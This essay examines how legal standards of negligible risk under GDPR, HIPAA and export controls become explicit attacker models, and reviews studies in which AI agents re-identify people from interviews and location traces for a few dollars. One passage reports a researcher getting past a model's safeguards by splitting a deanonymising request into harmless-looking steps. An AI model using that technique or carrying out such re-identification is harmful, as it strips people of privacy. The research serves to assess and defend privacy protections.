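# How legal standards of negligible or realistic risk become explicit attacker models

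## The legal standards and what an attacker model has to add

Lawmakers, regulators and companies often permit an activity only while some risk stays low, and they tend to state the limit in ordinary words. The risk must be "insignificant" or "very small", or the person responsible must not "know" of a danger. To apply such words, someone has to decide who might cause the harm and what that person could do. An attacker model explicitly specifies who attacks, with what resources, access and knowledge, for how long, and what counts as success. Errors can arise in translating a legal phrase into an attacker model, a test or a number.

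Suppose a hospital wants to publish the records of 20,000 patients so that anyone can study them. Staff have removed the names, but each row still holds a date of birth, a sex, a postcode, an admission date and a diagnosis. Under EU law the hospital may publish freely if the risk of re-identification is "insignificant". Re-identification means finding out which person a supposedly anonymous record is about. A lawyer can quote the standard and a statistician can count how many rows are unique, but neither can yet tell the hospital whether to publish, because that depends on who will look at the file and what other information they have.

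### The wording of the standards and what follows from them

The EU standard comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law. Recital 26, reproduced in ISW Legal's *Recital 26 Not Applicable to Anonymous Data*, makes identifiability depend on "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". Singling out means isolating one person's record from all the others. Cost, time and available technology all count in judging which means are reasonably likely to be used. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the binding articles. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), available on the legal database Lexploria, the EU's Court of Justice quoted the equivalent recital in the law for EU institutions, which lists the same three factors.

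The Court disregards a means of identification if the likelihood of identification appears in reality to be "insignificant", whether because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is prohibited by law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the board on which the EU's national privacy regulators sit, confirm that the likelihood need not be zero. Data that meets the standard is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it. The same file can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. In a 2026 compromise text on GDPR reform, the Council of the EU treats an entity that cannot identify anyone as "in principle" outside the regulation.

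In the United States, the corresponding rule for health data is the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Under this rule, the hospital can de-identify data in two ways. The first is to delete eighteen listed kinds of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify a patient. The hospital's table would fail this test because it contains full dates and five-digit ZIP codes, which are on the list. The second is to have an expert determine and document that "the risk is very small" that an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the data, alone or together with other reasonably available information. HHS, the US health department, accepts that both methods leave some risk, and it sets no numerical threshold for "very small". Once the data qualifies, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts its use or disclosure.

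Under export control law, whether a seller needs a licence can depend on the seller's state of mind. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines "knowledge" to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, and infers that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. Under BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, an exporter who knows that an item will be used in such weapons needs a licence, even if the item would not otherwise require one. BIS can also inform an exporter that a licence is necessary because there is "an unacceptable risk" of diversion to a forbidden use. If the exporter has no such knowledge or notice, and no other control applies, the exporter enters "NLR" (no license required) on the export filing and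 ships the item.

In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". It thought the new phrase was easier to understand and that companies already treated the two as the same. BIS received eighteen comments, nine of them from associations, and the most common complaint about the new definition was that it changed the substance of the law. According to the Federal Register (2006), BIS withdrew the proposal after concluding that it would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the rules more effective. "High probability" is still in use, and BIS (2025) applies it to advanced chips for training AI models, warning that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. BIS has also made the estimate itself for certain Chinese-designed chips, including three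 of Huawei's Ascend models. Freshfields' *BIS rescinds AI diffusion rule* reports that BIS declared a "high probability" that these chips lacked a licence they required.

Policies on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also use the idea of uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with an AI model than with other available tools, such as textbooks and a search engine. Developers publish safety frameworks with thresholds such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to someone building a biological weapon. If a model crosses the threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards or for withholding the model. Otherwise, the company may release it with its ordinary safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, uses the size of the harm instead. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a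 model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, but the Act lets them decide whether to release a model.

These standards tolerate very different amounts of risk. Under the wording that BIS proposed in 2004, an exporter who reasonably put the chance of diversion at 40 per cent would not have "known" of it, whereas a 40 per cent chance of identifying a hospital's patient would be far above "insignificant". But each standard sets a threshold, so a small difference in an estimate can change the legal result. An expert's slightly higher or lower estimate of the risk in the hospital's file can decide whether the whole Privacy Rule applies to it or none of it does, yet the legal text does not explain how to make that estimate.

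### The parts of an attacker model

An attacker model has to specify seven things before anyone can make that estimate: the actor, their resources, their access, their outside knowledge, the event that counts as success, the acceptable probability of success, and the period over which all this has to hold. Here they are for the hospital, with illustrative figures.

| Part | The hospital's entry |
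|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone who downloads the file, including a journalist, a data broker or a patient's neighbour |
| Resources | One skilled person for a month, rented computing, AI agents, $20,000 for outside data |
| Access | The complete file, permanently, with no contract and no account |
| Outside knowledge | Voter lists, news reports and social media; for the neighbour, the week a patient was in hospital |
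| Success event | Matching one patient to the right row with enough confidence to act on it |
| Acceptable probability | At most 1 in 1,000 for each patient |
| Time horizon | Ten years |

The UK's privacy regulator fills several of these rows with one imagined tester, the "motivated intruder". The EDPB instead lists possible attackers, including rogue employees, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals, and the circumstances decide which of them matter. HIPAA's expert looks at the anticipated recipient. The difference hardly matters for a file on a public website, where everyone is an anticipated recipient, but it matters a great deal if the hospital sends the file to a single laboratory. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company with ageing network security wants to share data with a public authority that would obey the law. The company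 still has to consider hackers, who could intercept the data and then steal the records needed to identify the people in it. A contract in which the laboratory promises not to identify anyone would help, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition.

A small change in the attacker's assumed resources or outside knowledge can reverse the result. According to HHS, linking a record to a name requires a record that stands out, a second source that contains names, and a way to relate the two. Year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code single out about 0.04 per cent of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and the five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. A voter list can then provide the names. HHS reports that the list is free in North Carolina and costs over $15,000 in Wisconsin. The attacker in the table, with $20,000 to spend, could buy the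 Wisconsin list. An attacker with $1,000 could not, so assuming the smaller budget would by itself make the same hospital file look safer in Wisconsin.

The neighbour can identify a patient without a list. In another EDPB example, a research institute keeps its patient table behind strong security and concludes that people who know the patients personally are extremely unlikely to see it, even after a leak. A hospital that publishes its table cannot make this argument, because anyone can see the table.

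The probability entry requires a choice between limiting the average risk and limiting each patient's risk. Suppose the hospital had set 1 in 1,000 as an average over its 20,000 patients. The average would hold even if twenty of them were certain to be identified, perhaps because they are very old or have a rare disease, and everyone else ran no risk. The EDPB rules this out because it considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. With the limit applied to each patient separately, an attacker who guessed at every row might still get about twenty right, but could not tell them from the 19,980 wrong guesses. The EDPB does not count such a technique as effective. So the hospital has to define the success event and the probability together, since neither means much without the other.

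PANELFIT's *Definition of Anonymous* lists what can change over time: new actors, new outside information, new methods and more computing power. HHS notes that some experts issue certificates that expire, but that data already released does not necessarily lose its protection when they do. Under the EDPB's stricter position, data becomes personal again if the likelihood of identification rises above the insignificant, and the organisation responsible must answer for any processing of it. A ten-year horizon therefore depends on a guess about what attackers will have in 2036, and the hospital can at best leave a margin for error.

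### Two meanings of "negligible"

In law, "negligible" has its everyday meaning of too unlikely to matter in practice. IAPP's *Recital 26, the Digital Omnibus and why deidentification statements are becoming inevitable* accordingly contrasts the GDPR's test with the question of what someone with unlimited time, resources and technology could do. Cryptographers have an exact definition of a negligible probability, but it applies to a whole function. Let *n* be the security parameter, usually the length of a key in bits, and let *f*(*n*) be an attacker's chance of success. Then *f* is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial, meaning that for every positive polynomial *p*, *f*(*n*) < 1/*p*(*n*) for all sufficiently large *n*.

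One guess at a random *n*-bit key succeeds with probability 2^(−*n*), which is negligible in this sense. The definition is useful because the probability of success stays negligible even after polynomially many guesses. For example, an attacker who makes *n*³ guesses succeeds with probability at most *n*³/2^*n*, which is also negligible. Cryptographers can then ignore any attacker whose computing time grows only polynomially with *n*.

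The cryptographic definition of negligible does not help the hospital, which publishes one file of one size and needs to know the risk of that file. One reason is that the definition constrains no single case. A function that equals 1 up to *n* = 1,000 and 2^(−*n*) after that is negligible, so a system could fail every time at the size people use and still satisfy the definition. Conversely, 10^(−30)/*n* is not negligible, though no judge would be concerned about a risk that small.

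Computation is not the main obstacle to an attack on patient records. A cryptographic key is secret because someone drew it at random, but relatives, employers and public registers already hold a patient's date of birth, and a laptop can match two lists very quickly. If anything stops the attacker, it is the price of a list, the law, or not knowing whether a given person was ever a patient, and the cryptographic definition accounts for none of these.

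A mathematical obstacle would remain even if the others went away. Let *n* now be the number of patients, and suppose the law required that replacing any one patient's record change the probability of any published result by at most δ(*n*), with δ negligible. If every patient in a dataset has diabetes, we can replace the records one at a time until none does. The *n* replacements change the probability of any result by at most *n*·δ(*n*) in total, which is still negligible. The hospital would therefore publish practically the same thing whether all its patients had diabetes or none did, and nobody could learn anything from what it published. For statistics to be useful, each person must have more than a negligible influence on the result, and someone has to decide how much more to allow.

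### Four tests of a translation

If no definition settles in advance whether a legal standard has been translated correctly into an attacker model, trust in the translation has to come from how it holds up afterwards. One test is whether it has survived skilled attack, usually by a red team, a group that an organisation asks to attack its own system. A successful attack can settle the question, since the EDPB accepts that a technique may succeed by identifying one person in a large dataset. A failed attack is harder to interpret. If two analysts fail after a week with public sources, that shows little about what a data broker could do with a month and a commercial database, so a failure can be interpreted only in light of the red team's time, people, money, computing power and access.

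An attacker model must also satisfy courts and regulators, who may reject the attacker its designers chose. In *OC v Commission*, which the EDPB discusses, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a press release contained personal data. The Court noted that press releases go to journalists, some of whom have better research skills than the average person, and required an assessment from at least their point of view. A model built around the average reader would not have met that requirement, however carefully it had been tested.

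The protection an attacker budget provides can also shrink over time, even if the budget stays the same. The hospital's "one skilled person for a month" fixes the amount of labour, but not how much attacking that person can do. The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of known re-identification techniques and to make it quicker to gather scattered public information, which would reduce the protection from budgets written before such agents existed.

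The last test is whether anyone can revise the translation when it fails another test. Expiring certificates and periodic reassessment, which the EDPB recommends as good practice, give the hospital a chance to revise it. They work well for monthly releases to a known recipient, where an expert can tighten the next file, but they help much less with a table on a public website, because other people already have copies.

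## Describing the intruder in privacy law

The UK kept the wording of Recital 26 when it left the EU, so a hospital in Leeds and a hospital in Lyon must both ask which means someone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify the patients in a file. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes one person and has the Leeds hospital ask whether that person would succeed. The EDPB would instead have the Lyon hospital work out who could get hold of the file, and then consider what each of them could do with it.

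### The ICO's motivated intruder

The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* (March 2025) says that organisations must use the motivated intruder test to help them judge whether apparently anonymous data could identify anyone. The intruder wants to identify a person in the data, is "reasonably competent", and can use the internet, libraries and public documents. They can also investigate, for example by questioning people who may know the person or advertising for them to come forward. The obvious sources listed by the ICO include the electoral roll, the Land Registry, church records, genealogy websites, press archives, social media and generative AI chatbots.

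This is a minimum, and the standard rises with the value of the data. For financial data or confidential files, an organisation should also consider intruders who have specialist knowledge or equipment, or who would commit a crime to get the data. The ICO names investigative journalists, estranged partners, stalkers, industrial spies, and researchers who want to show that an anonymisation method fails. These intruders would attack the same file differently. An estranged partner may know the week of a patient's hospital stay but lack the tools and skill of a spy who knows nothing about the patients.

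The guidance excludes few people outright. Doctors and financial advisers often know a great deal about someone, but the ICO thinks they are unlikely to be intruders if professional rules bind them to confidentiality, unless something such as money might lead them to break those rules. The ICO is also somewhat cautious about personal knowledge, and says an organisation needs a reasonable basis for thinking that someone has it and might use it. For example, the electoral register can show that a Mr Stevens lives at a certain address, but only a neighbour who has talked to his wife knows that he is in hospital.

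An educated guess does not count either, even if it is right. In one of the ICO's examples, a bike-sharing service publishes the approximate distance each bike has travelled. Someone who knows a keen cyclist might guess which bike that person rides, but many bikes have similar totals, so they cannot tell whether the guess is correct.

An organisation may run the test itself or hire someone, and the ICO suggests that outside specialists may know of data and techniques that staff have overlooked. The ICO does not specify a number of hours, a budget or an acceptable success rate, so a hospital that tests its own file also decides how much effort to put into the test.

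The risk of identification can change from year to year. The ICO describes a public authority that releases statistics about a programme's participants three years in a row but refuses in the fourth, because the programme has shrunk, press coverage has grown, and a high-profile event has given people a reason to look for the participants. The ICO has been reviewing its guidance since the UK amended its data protection law in June 2025, so the guidance may change too.

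### The EDPB's relevant entities

Under the draft guidelines of July 2026, the first step is to list the people and organisations for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous. Each is a "relevant entity", and the EDPB normally judges the data from that entity's perspective. If a hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute that decides for itself what to do with them, the institute's capabilities matter. But if a retailer sends customer records to an agency that only analyses them on the retailer's behalf, the retailer's capabilities determine whether the data is anonymous for both, because otherwise a company could escape the GDPR by outsourcing.

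The next step is to ask what means each entity could use. These range from reading a document to hiring an expert. In one example, a company's business partner lacks the skill to re-identify anyone but could easily pay a third party to do it, so the technique still counts among the partner's means. The EDPB calls this a chain of means, which can include transferring the data. If an entity is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and nobody can rule out that the recipient could identify people, the data is personal for both.

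The list of possible attackers, from neighbours to cybercriminals, is useful mainly because it shows how they differ in knowledge, access to data, resources and legal limits. Friends and relatives often know a lot about a person but seldom see the data. Domestic intelligence agencies have money, experts and legal powers. Foreign agencies have similar resources, and the same laws may not restrain them. "Unethical companies" may hold large datasets of their own and exploit legal grey areas.

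The EDPB warns against relying on "lack of motivation" to rule out potential attackers, for example because they have no interest in a hospital's patients. Motives are hard to establish and can change, people do not always act on them, and identification can happen by accident or because an outsider forces it. The hospital may still consider how far a re-identified record's value to an attacker would offset the effort, and what the attacker would risk.

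The EDPB presumes that people generally follow the law, so an assessment can normally exclude illegal means unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that someone will use them. Such evidence might show that the prohibition is not effectively enforced, that the gains from breaking it outweigh the risks, that the data is poorly protected, or that people have broken the rule in comparable situations. Contracts carry less weight than laws because the parties can revise or ignore them. The EDPB lets reliable, verifiable and enforceable contracts support technical measures, but not replace them.

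The EDPB calls this the contextual approach, and it is laborious. The draft also offers a simplified approach, in which the organisation ignores the differences between entities and asks whether anyone could identify a person. An organisation using the contextual approach may overlook an attacker and wrongly call data anonymous, while one using the simplified approach may treat data as personal although no real attacker could use it. The simplified approach does not change the legal standard, so a complainant cannot rely on it to prove that data is personal. An organisation can start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one only for attacks it has not yet ruled out.

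The EDPB's Example 22 applies the contextual approach to the research institute with the well-guarded patient table, which lists each patient's diagnosis, sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Anyone who knows a patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and knows that the patient is in the table, can link the table to other data about that patient. The institute assumes that the table may leak one day despite its security. It counts as relevant its own authorised members, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities, and anyone who gets the table from one of these. It then considers which of them would know that a given patient is in the table. Its members never met the patients, and no record remains of who took part. Friends and relatives would know, but the institute has already excluded them because they are very unlikely to see even a leaked copy. Nobody left on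 the list therefore has all the information needed to link the table to a patient.

The ICO's intruder might get further, because that intruder can advertise for people who know about a patient. A hacker who had the table could do the same, or could post it on a website where relatives might find it. The EDPB's own idea of a chain of means seems to cover this. So the institute's conclusion depends on a leak being both unlikely and small, and the example gives little reason to expect that it would stay small.

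In other respects the EDPB's attackers are more formidable, since they include states. They are also harder to test against. A hospital can pay an investigator to act as the ICO's intruder for a week, but it cannot hire a foreign intelligence agency, so it has to assess that attacker by reasoning alone. The two methods will often give the same result for a file on a public website. Their results are more likely to differ for a file that few people hold, where the EDPB's method depends on correctly judging who will never see it.

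The EDPB's text is still a draft. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) described it as the first major update of European anonymisation guidance in over a decade and gave 30 October 2026 as the end of the consultation. In November, *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) still used the July version and noted that the board might change it in response to comments on inconsistencies.

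### What courts have asked of the attacker

The EU case law began with a modest attacker. *Breyer*, decided in 2016, concerned internet addresses that German government websites had logged. The website operators could not identify a visitor, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court of Justice did not require one party to hold all the information needed for identification. The EDPB also takes from the case that if the law gives someone a way to obtain the missing information, that way counts as a means reasonably likely to be used. *OC v Commission*, the press-release case, considered identification by investigative journalists, and the EDPB cites it to show that the law sets no conditions on who may do the identifying.

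*EDPS v SRB* concerned whose ability to identify people matters. The Single Resolution Board, the EU's authority for failing banks, had passed on people's comments without their names. It argued that it had no duty to tell them about the recipient if the recipient could not identify them. The Court disagreed, as the EDPB explains, because the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and the Board could identify them at that moment. Data may therefore be anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, while the sender still has a duty to inform the people concerned.

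Two national courts have since dealt with companies that tried to have the attacker treated as weak. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) discusses both cases. In *Sociétés Gers et autres*, decided in February 2026, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, considered two databases that a health data company had built from data in doctors' and pharmacies' software. One held 13.4 million consultations under 4 million patient codes, and the other held about 78 million client identifiers from 8,500 pharmacies. The databases contained no patient names, but they included ages, sexes, illnesses, medicines, dates and sometimes the exact time of a visit. The pharmacy data also identified the prescribing doctor, whose name anyone could find with an online search.

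The French privacy regulator, the CNIL, showed that ordinary spreadsheet software and the companies' own list of codes were enough to reconstruct a person's path through the health system. The Conseil d'État accepted this as proof that the data was personal. According to Stalla-Bourdillon, the court considered it irrelevant that nobody had identified a patient. The court hardly had to describe an attacker, since almost anyone with a laptop could carry out the reconstruction.

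The British case involved real attackers, criminals who collected details of more than 5.6 million payment cards from the retailer DSG over nine months in 2017 and 2018. For most cards they got only the number and expiry date. The ICO fined DSG £500,000, which a tribunal later halved. DSG argued that its security duty did not cover the theft of data from which the thieves could not identify anyone, and a second tribunal agreed. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, holding that a company must protect data that is personal in its own hands, whether or not a thief could identify anyone from it. Stalla-Bourdillon reports the court's reason, which was that the opposite rule would expose people to "real and substantial risks of harm".

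The attacker's abilities can therefore determine whether a recipient holds personal data without affecting whether the original holder must protect it. None of these judgments quantifies disproportionate effort. The court did not need a figure in *Gers* because the effort was so small. The difficult cases lie between attacks that require only a spreadsheet and those that require the resources of an intelligence agency.

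### The dispute over who writes the criteria

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to do some of this work itself, through an Article 41a in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The article would have let the Commission specify, after consulting the EDPB, when pseudonymised data falls outside the GDPR. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and someone may still hold the key. The Commission would have used an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted by a law.

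The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected to such acts in February 2026. According to Stalla-Bourdillon, they argued that the acts would in effect redefine personal data, and that only independent supervisory authorities, subject to the courts, may apply the GDPR's definitions.

The Council of the EU sided with them. Its compromise text of May 2026 removed the power and asked the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation within twelve months of the law's entry into force. It also removed from the binding articles a proposed definition of personal data that would have depended on what each holder can do, leaving only a recital about a holder's "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026), whose institute had supported the Commission's version, objects that the EDPB would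 now define the limits of its own jurisdiction in opinions that the EU courts will generally not review.

The worry about the EDPB is fair, but the Commission is not a neutral drafter either. In July 2026 it specified anonymisation measures for one dataset, Google's search records, under a competition law that also requires the data to stay useful to rival search engines. Stalla-Bourdillon had already warned that a duty to keep data useful tends to favour usefulness over anonymisation. When Barczentewicz wrote on 11 June 2026, the wider reform was still before the Council, which might agree its position that month, before the reform went to the European Parliament.

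### Intruder tests, from directories to AI agents

Intruder tests count the people an attacker can identify, which legal argument does not do. The ICO refers organisations to guidance on such tests from the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency. A good test needs people whose identities the testers can check afterwards and who will not be harmed if the attack succeeds.

In an early test in 2007, John Krumm took two weeks of GPS traces from 172 drivers, inferred where each driver lived, and looked up the addresses in a free online directory. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) recounts that this named about 5 per cent of the drivers. The directory had no listing for 43 per cent of the addresses that drivers had reported, and the software for turning coordinates into addresses was poor.

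Thees and colleagues tried something similar with AI agents, language models that plan their own steps and use tools such as web search. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to the attack, and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. The agents assumed that the place with the most signals at night was the home and looked up the building in a federal register. If it was a large apartment block, they might stop there. Otherwise, they searched directories for residents and looked for confirmation on employers' websites and social media.

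The agents named 19 people and were right about 18. The researchers' manual check found that only 25 of the 43 could be fully identified, so the agents found nearly three quarters of those they could have. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24. The sample is small and the traces were simulated. Real traces would be noisier but would also show where people spend their free time, which could help an attacker.

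Several other studies used a set of interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they use AI, and Anthropic redacted some details before publication. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out the 24 scientists who seemed to discuss published work and had a model with web search look for it. The search found the publication for six of them, and some of these were dissertations, which have a single author. An attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li bypassed the model's safeguards against such requests by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps.

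Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". On that view, the company had never relied on the interviews being anonymous. But Li points out that the interviewer had assured participants from the general workforce that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them.

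Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, attacked 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that they had identified nine correctly. Nobody can confirm that figure because the true identities are not public. For a firmer test, they collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links, and an agent then tried to identify the person. It got 226 right and 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

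The same group matched LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they tuned the attack so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found 45 per cent of the matches. An older method, adapted from an attack on Netflix film ratings, found 0.1 per cent. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may be too high for the average user, because people who link their accounts in public probably care less about anonymity than most.

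The last column of this table divides the cost of all attempts by the number of correct identifications. It leaves out the researchers' time.

| Study | Targets | Correct | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists' interviews | 6 | Under $0.50 | Under $2 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226 | $1–4 | About $1.50–6 |
| Thees and colleagues | 43 location traces | 18 | $2.24 | About $5.35 |

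Each of these studies chose targets who could probably be found, or at least did not sample the public at random. The success rate is much lower across all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 transcripts with verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a different procedure and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent.

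Nobody could verify those matches, so Wen and Li also built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had answered questions about themselves under their own names on a Reddit forum. The interviews left out direct identifiers, and the researchers blocked search results from that forum. The five best model configurations each identified 47 or 48 per cent of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These people had sought some publicity, so the rate is a poor guide to how identifiable the general public would be.

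Common defences gave only partial protection. Wen and Li tried them on 143 of the interviews that at least one model had already solved. Masking names, places and organisations lowered the average success rate only from 75 to 62 per cent, because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone even without a name. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34 per cent but made the interviews inaccurate. Some models' responses mentioned the contradictions and attributed them to transcription errors.

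### What is left of time, cost and labour

The test of disproportionate time, cost and labour never gave a single target much protection against a determined person. Lermen and colleagues think that their agents use the same clues as a skilled investigator would, and a stalker with a free weekend could always have followed those clues. The test did protect large groups, since no one could spend a weekend on each of a thousand strangers, but agents now let someone investigate that many people for a few dollars each.

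The imaginary attacker of the hospital's file, with $20,000 to spend, could pay for almost 9,000 attempts at the price that Thees and colleagues report, but none of these studies provides a success rate for such a file. A row with a birth date, a postcode and a diagnosis gives a search engine far less information than an interview about a research project or the coordinates of a house.

In Wen and Li's experiments, once a person's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified the person correctly 91 per cent of the time. But even the best configuration's searches returned the name for only 53 per cent of the people. This suggests that the remaining difficulty is the scarcity of public information, since sifting it now takes little labour. Of the factors the EDPB lists, the availability of additional information should therefore now count most, and the attacker's patience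 very little.

Cheap attempts also weaken the argument that an identification is only guesswork. Both regulators disregard an attacker who is sometimes right but cannot tell when. In Wen and Li's study, the models label their answers by confidence. For six of the configurations with web search, 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those marked high-confidence. An attacker can run the model on everyone and keep only the confident answers. An identification made this way is more than an educated guess, and under the EDPB's draft one such success in a large dataset may be enough.

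A defender could reply that the price advantage is partly conjecture, because neither Thees and colleagues nor Lermen and colleagues timed human investigators on the same task. The closest measurement Thees and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Robin Staab and colleagues, in which models inferred traits such as location and income from text about 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost. Naming a person is harder than inferring such traits. Results also depend heavily on the data. In a test on Google search records, d'Entremont and colleagues re-identified only 0.094 per cent of the 98,501 people they targeted, at about €105 for each verified match. They still considered that cost too low to deter an attacker.

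The law might still deter some attackers when the effort required no longer does. But the presumption that people obey the law doesn't hold if there is evidence that nobody can enforce it, and Thees and colleagues note that an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with an AI provider. The refusals that providers build into their own models would not stop this attacker either.

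Any assessment of effort also goes out of date quickly. On the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, succeeded 42 per cent of the time with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, reached 95 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. The gap overstates general progress, because the models are of different classes and Wen and Li had selected interviews that some model could solve. Even so, a hospital that tested its file with the best cheap tool in 2025 would have good reason to test it again. An organisation can no longer safely argue from effort alone when the data are free text or location traces about people with a public presence. The argument remains sound where the missing information is private, as with the list of participants that the EDPB's research institute no longer has.

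### When the data is an AI model

The question of anonymity can also apply to a trained model. The model contains no rows of data, but it may retain facts about people in its training data, which a user can try to extract through queries. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A developer who claims anonymity must show that, given all the means reasonably likely to be used, there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data from the model and of someone obtaining it through queries, even by accident. The CNIL expects developers to support such a claim by attacking their own models and documenting the results.

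Wen and Li's experiments suggest what such an attack might find. With web search switched off, three open-weight models still identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the 822 people. The models had evidently learned enough about these people in training to recognise them from a description. Most of this information was probably public, but public information about a named person is still personal data under the GDPR.

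The EDPB's 2026 draft contains a test that fits this situation in principle. To find out whether an inference about a person comes from that person's own data, an organisation can compare two versions of its planned release, one made with the person's records and one without. If the inference works equally well with both, it comes from general knowledge about the population and does not count against anonymity. The comparison takes minutes for a table of statistics, but for a large language model it would mean retraining the model for each person tested. The EDPB accepts other evidence, such as tracing how the model reached its answer or showing that anyone could have inferred the same thing from general knowledge. Tracing is difficult with a large neural network, and the general-knowledge argument does not work for a fact that only a few web pages mention.

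## Numerical limits on the chance of re-identification

An intruder test shows how well a file withstood one team on one occasion. An expert who certifies a file under HIPAA usually calculates the risk instead, and then needs a limit to compare it with. According to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, HHS considered setting a maximum probability of identification, such as 0.01, while drafting the rule, but decided that it was "premature to assign mathematical precision to the 'art' of deidentification".

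HHS still lets the expert choose the number, because a risk calculated for one recipient may be wrong for another. HHS can ask to see the expert's documentation, but *De-identification of Personal Information*, from the US standards agency NIST, points out that the organisation need not publish the determination or even acknowledge that it exists. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell what level of risk the expert counted as "very small" in a given case.

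HIPAA's other route, Safe Harbor, replaces the calculation with a list of eighteen identifiers to delete, but it still implies a level of risk. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin of Vanderbilt University estimated that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code would single out between 0.01 and 0.25 per cent of people, depending on the state. Some experts treat Safe Harbor as the national standard for acceptable risk, although its rules came somewhat arbitrarily from Census Bureau practice and a couple of simulation studies.

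### Group size as a limit

Most of the limits that experts use are minimum group sizes based on k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998. The expert first chooses the quasi-identifiers, attributes that don't name anyone but that an attacker might know from elsewhere, such as a birth date or a postcode. A file is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least *k* − 1 others. To achieve this, the expert makes values coarser, for example by turning ages into five-year bands, and deletes values that still stand out. A diagnosis is often left unchanged because researchers need it.

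If an attacker knows that a patient is in the file but cannot distinguish between the *k* matching rows, a guess is right with probability 1/*k*. A minimum group size therefore caps this probability. El Emam, Paton and colleagues (2011) list the precedents in *De-identifying a public use microdata file*. Some organisations accept groups of three, or a probability of 0.33, under quite restrictive conditions. Groups of five, or 0.2, are common when the recipient is a trusted researcher or signs a contract. For their own file, a public sample of Canadian hospital stays, they considered groups of 20 and 25, or 0.05 and 0.04, and assumed that the attacker had unlimited time and money. The European Commission's order on Google's search records uses a group size of 1,000.

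### Three attackers and three denominators

The probability also depends on what the attacker knows about who is in the file. Khaled El Emam, the Canadian researcher behind much of this work, distinguishes three attacks. Practitioners' guides such as Accountable's *HIPAA Expert Determination Method for De‑Identification* call them prosecutor, journalist and marketer attacks, though the names have little to do with anyone's profession. For example, the hospital's file might include 11 women aged 40 to 44 from a district where 440 women of that age live.

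| Attack | What the attacker knows or wants | Formula | Result for this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Knows that a certain woman is in the file | 1/*f* | 1 in 11 |
| Journalist | Does not know whether she is in the file | 1/*F* | 1 in 440 |
| Marketer | Wants to name as many patients as possible | sum of *f*/*F* over all groups | 1/40 of a correct match |

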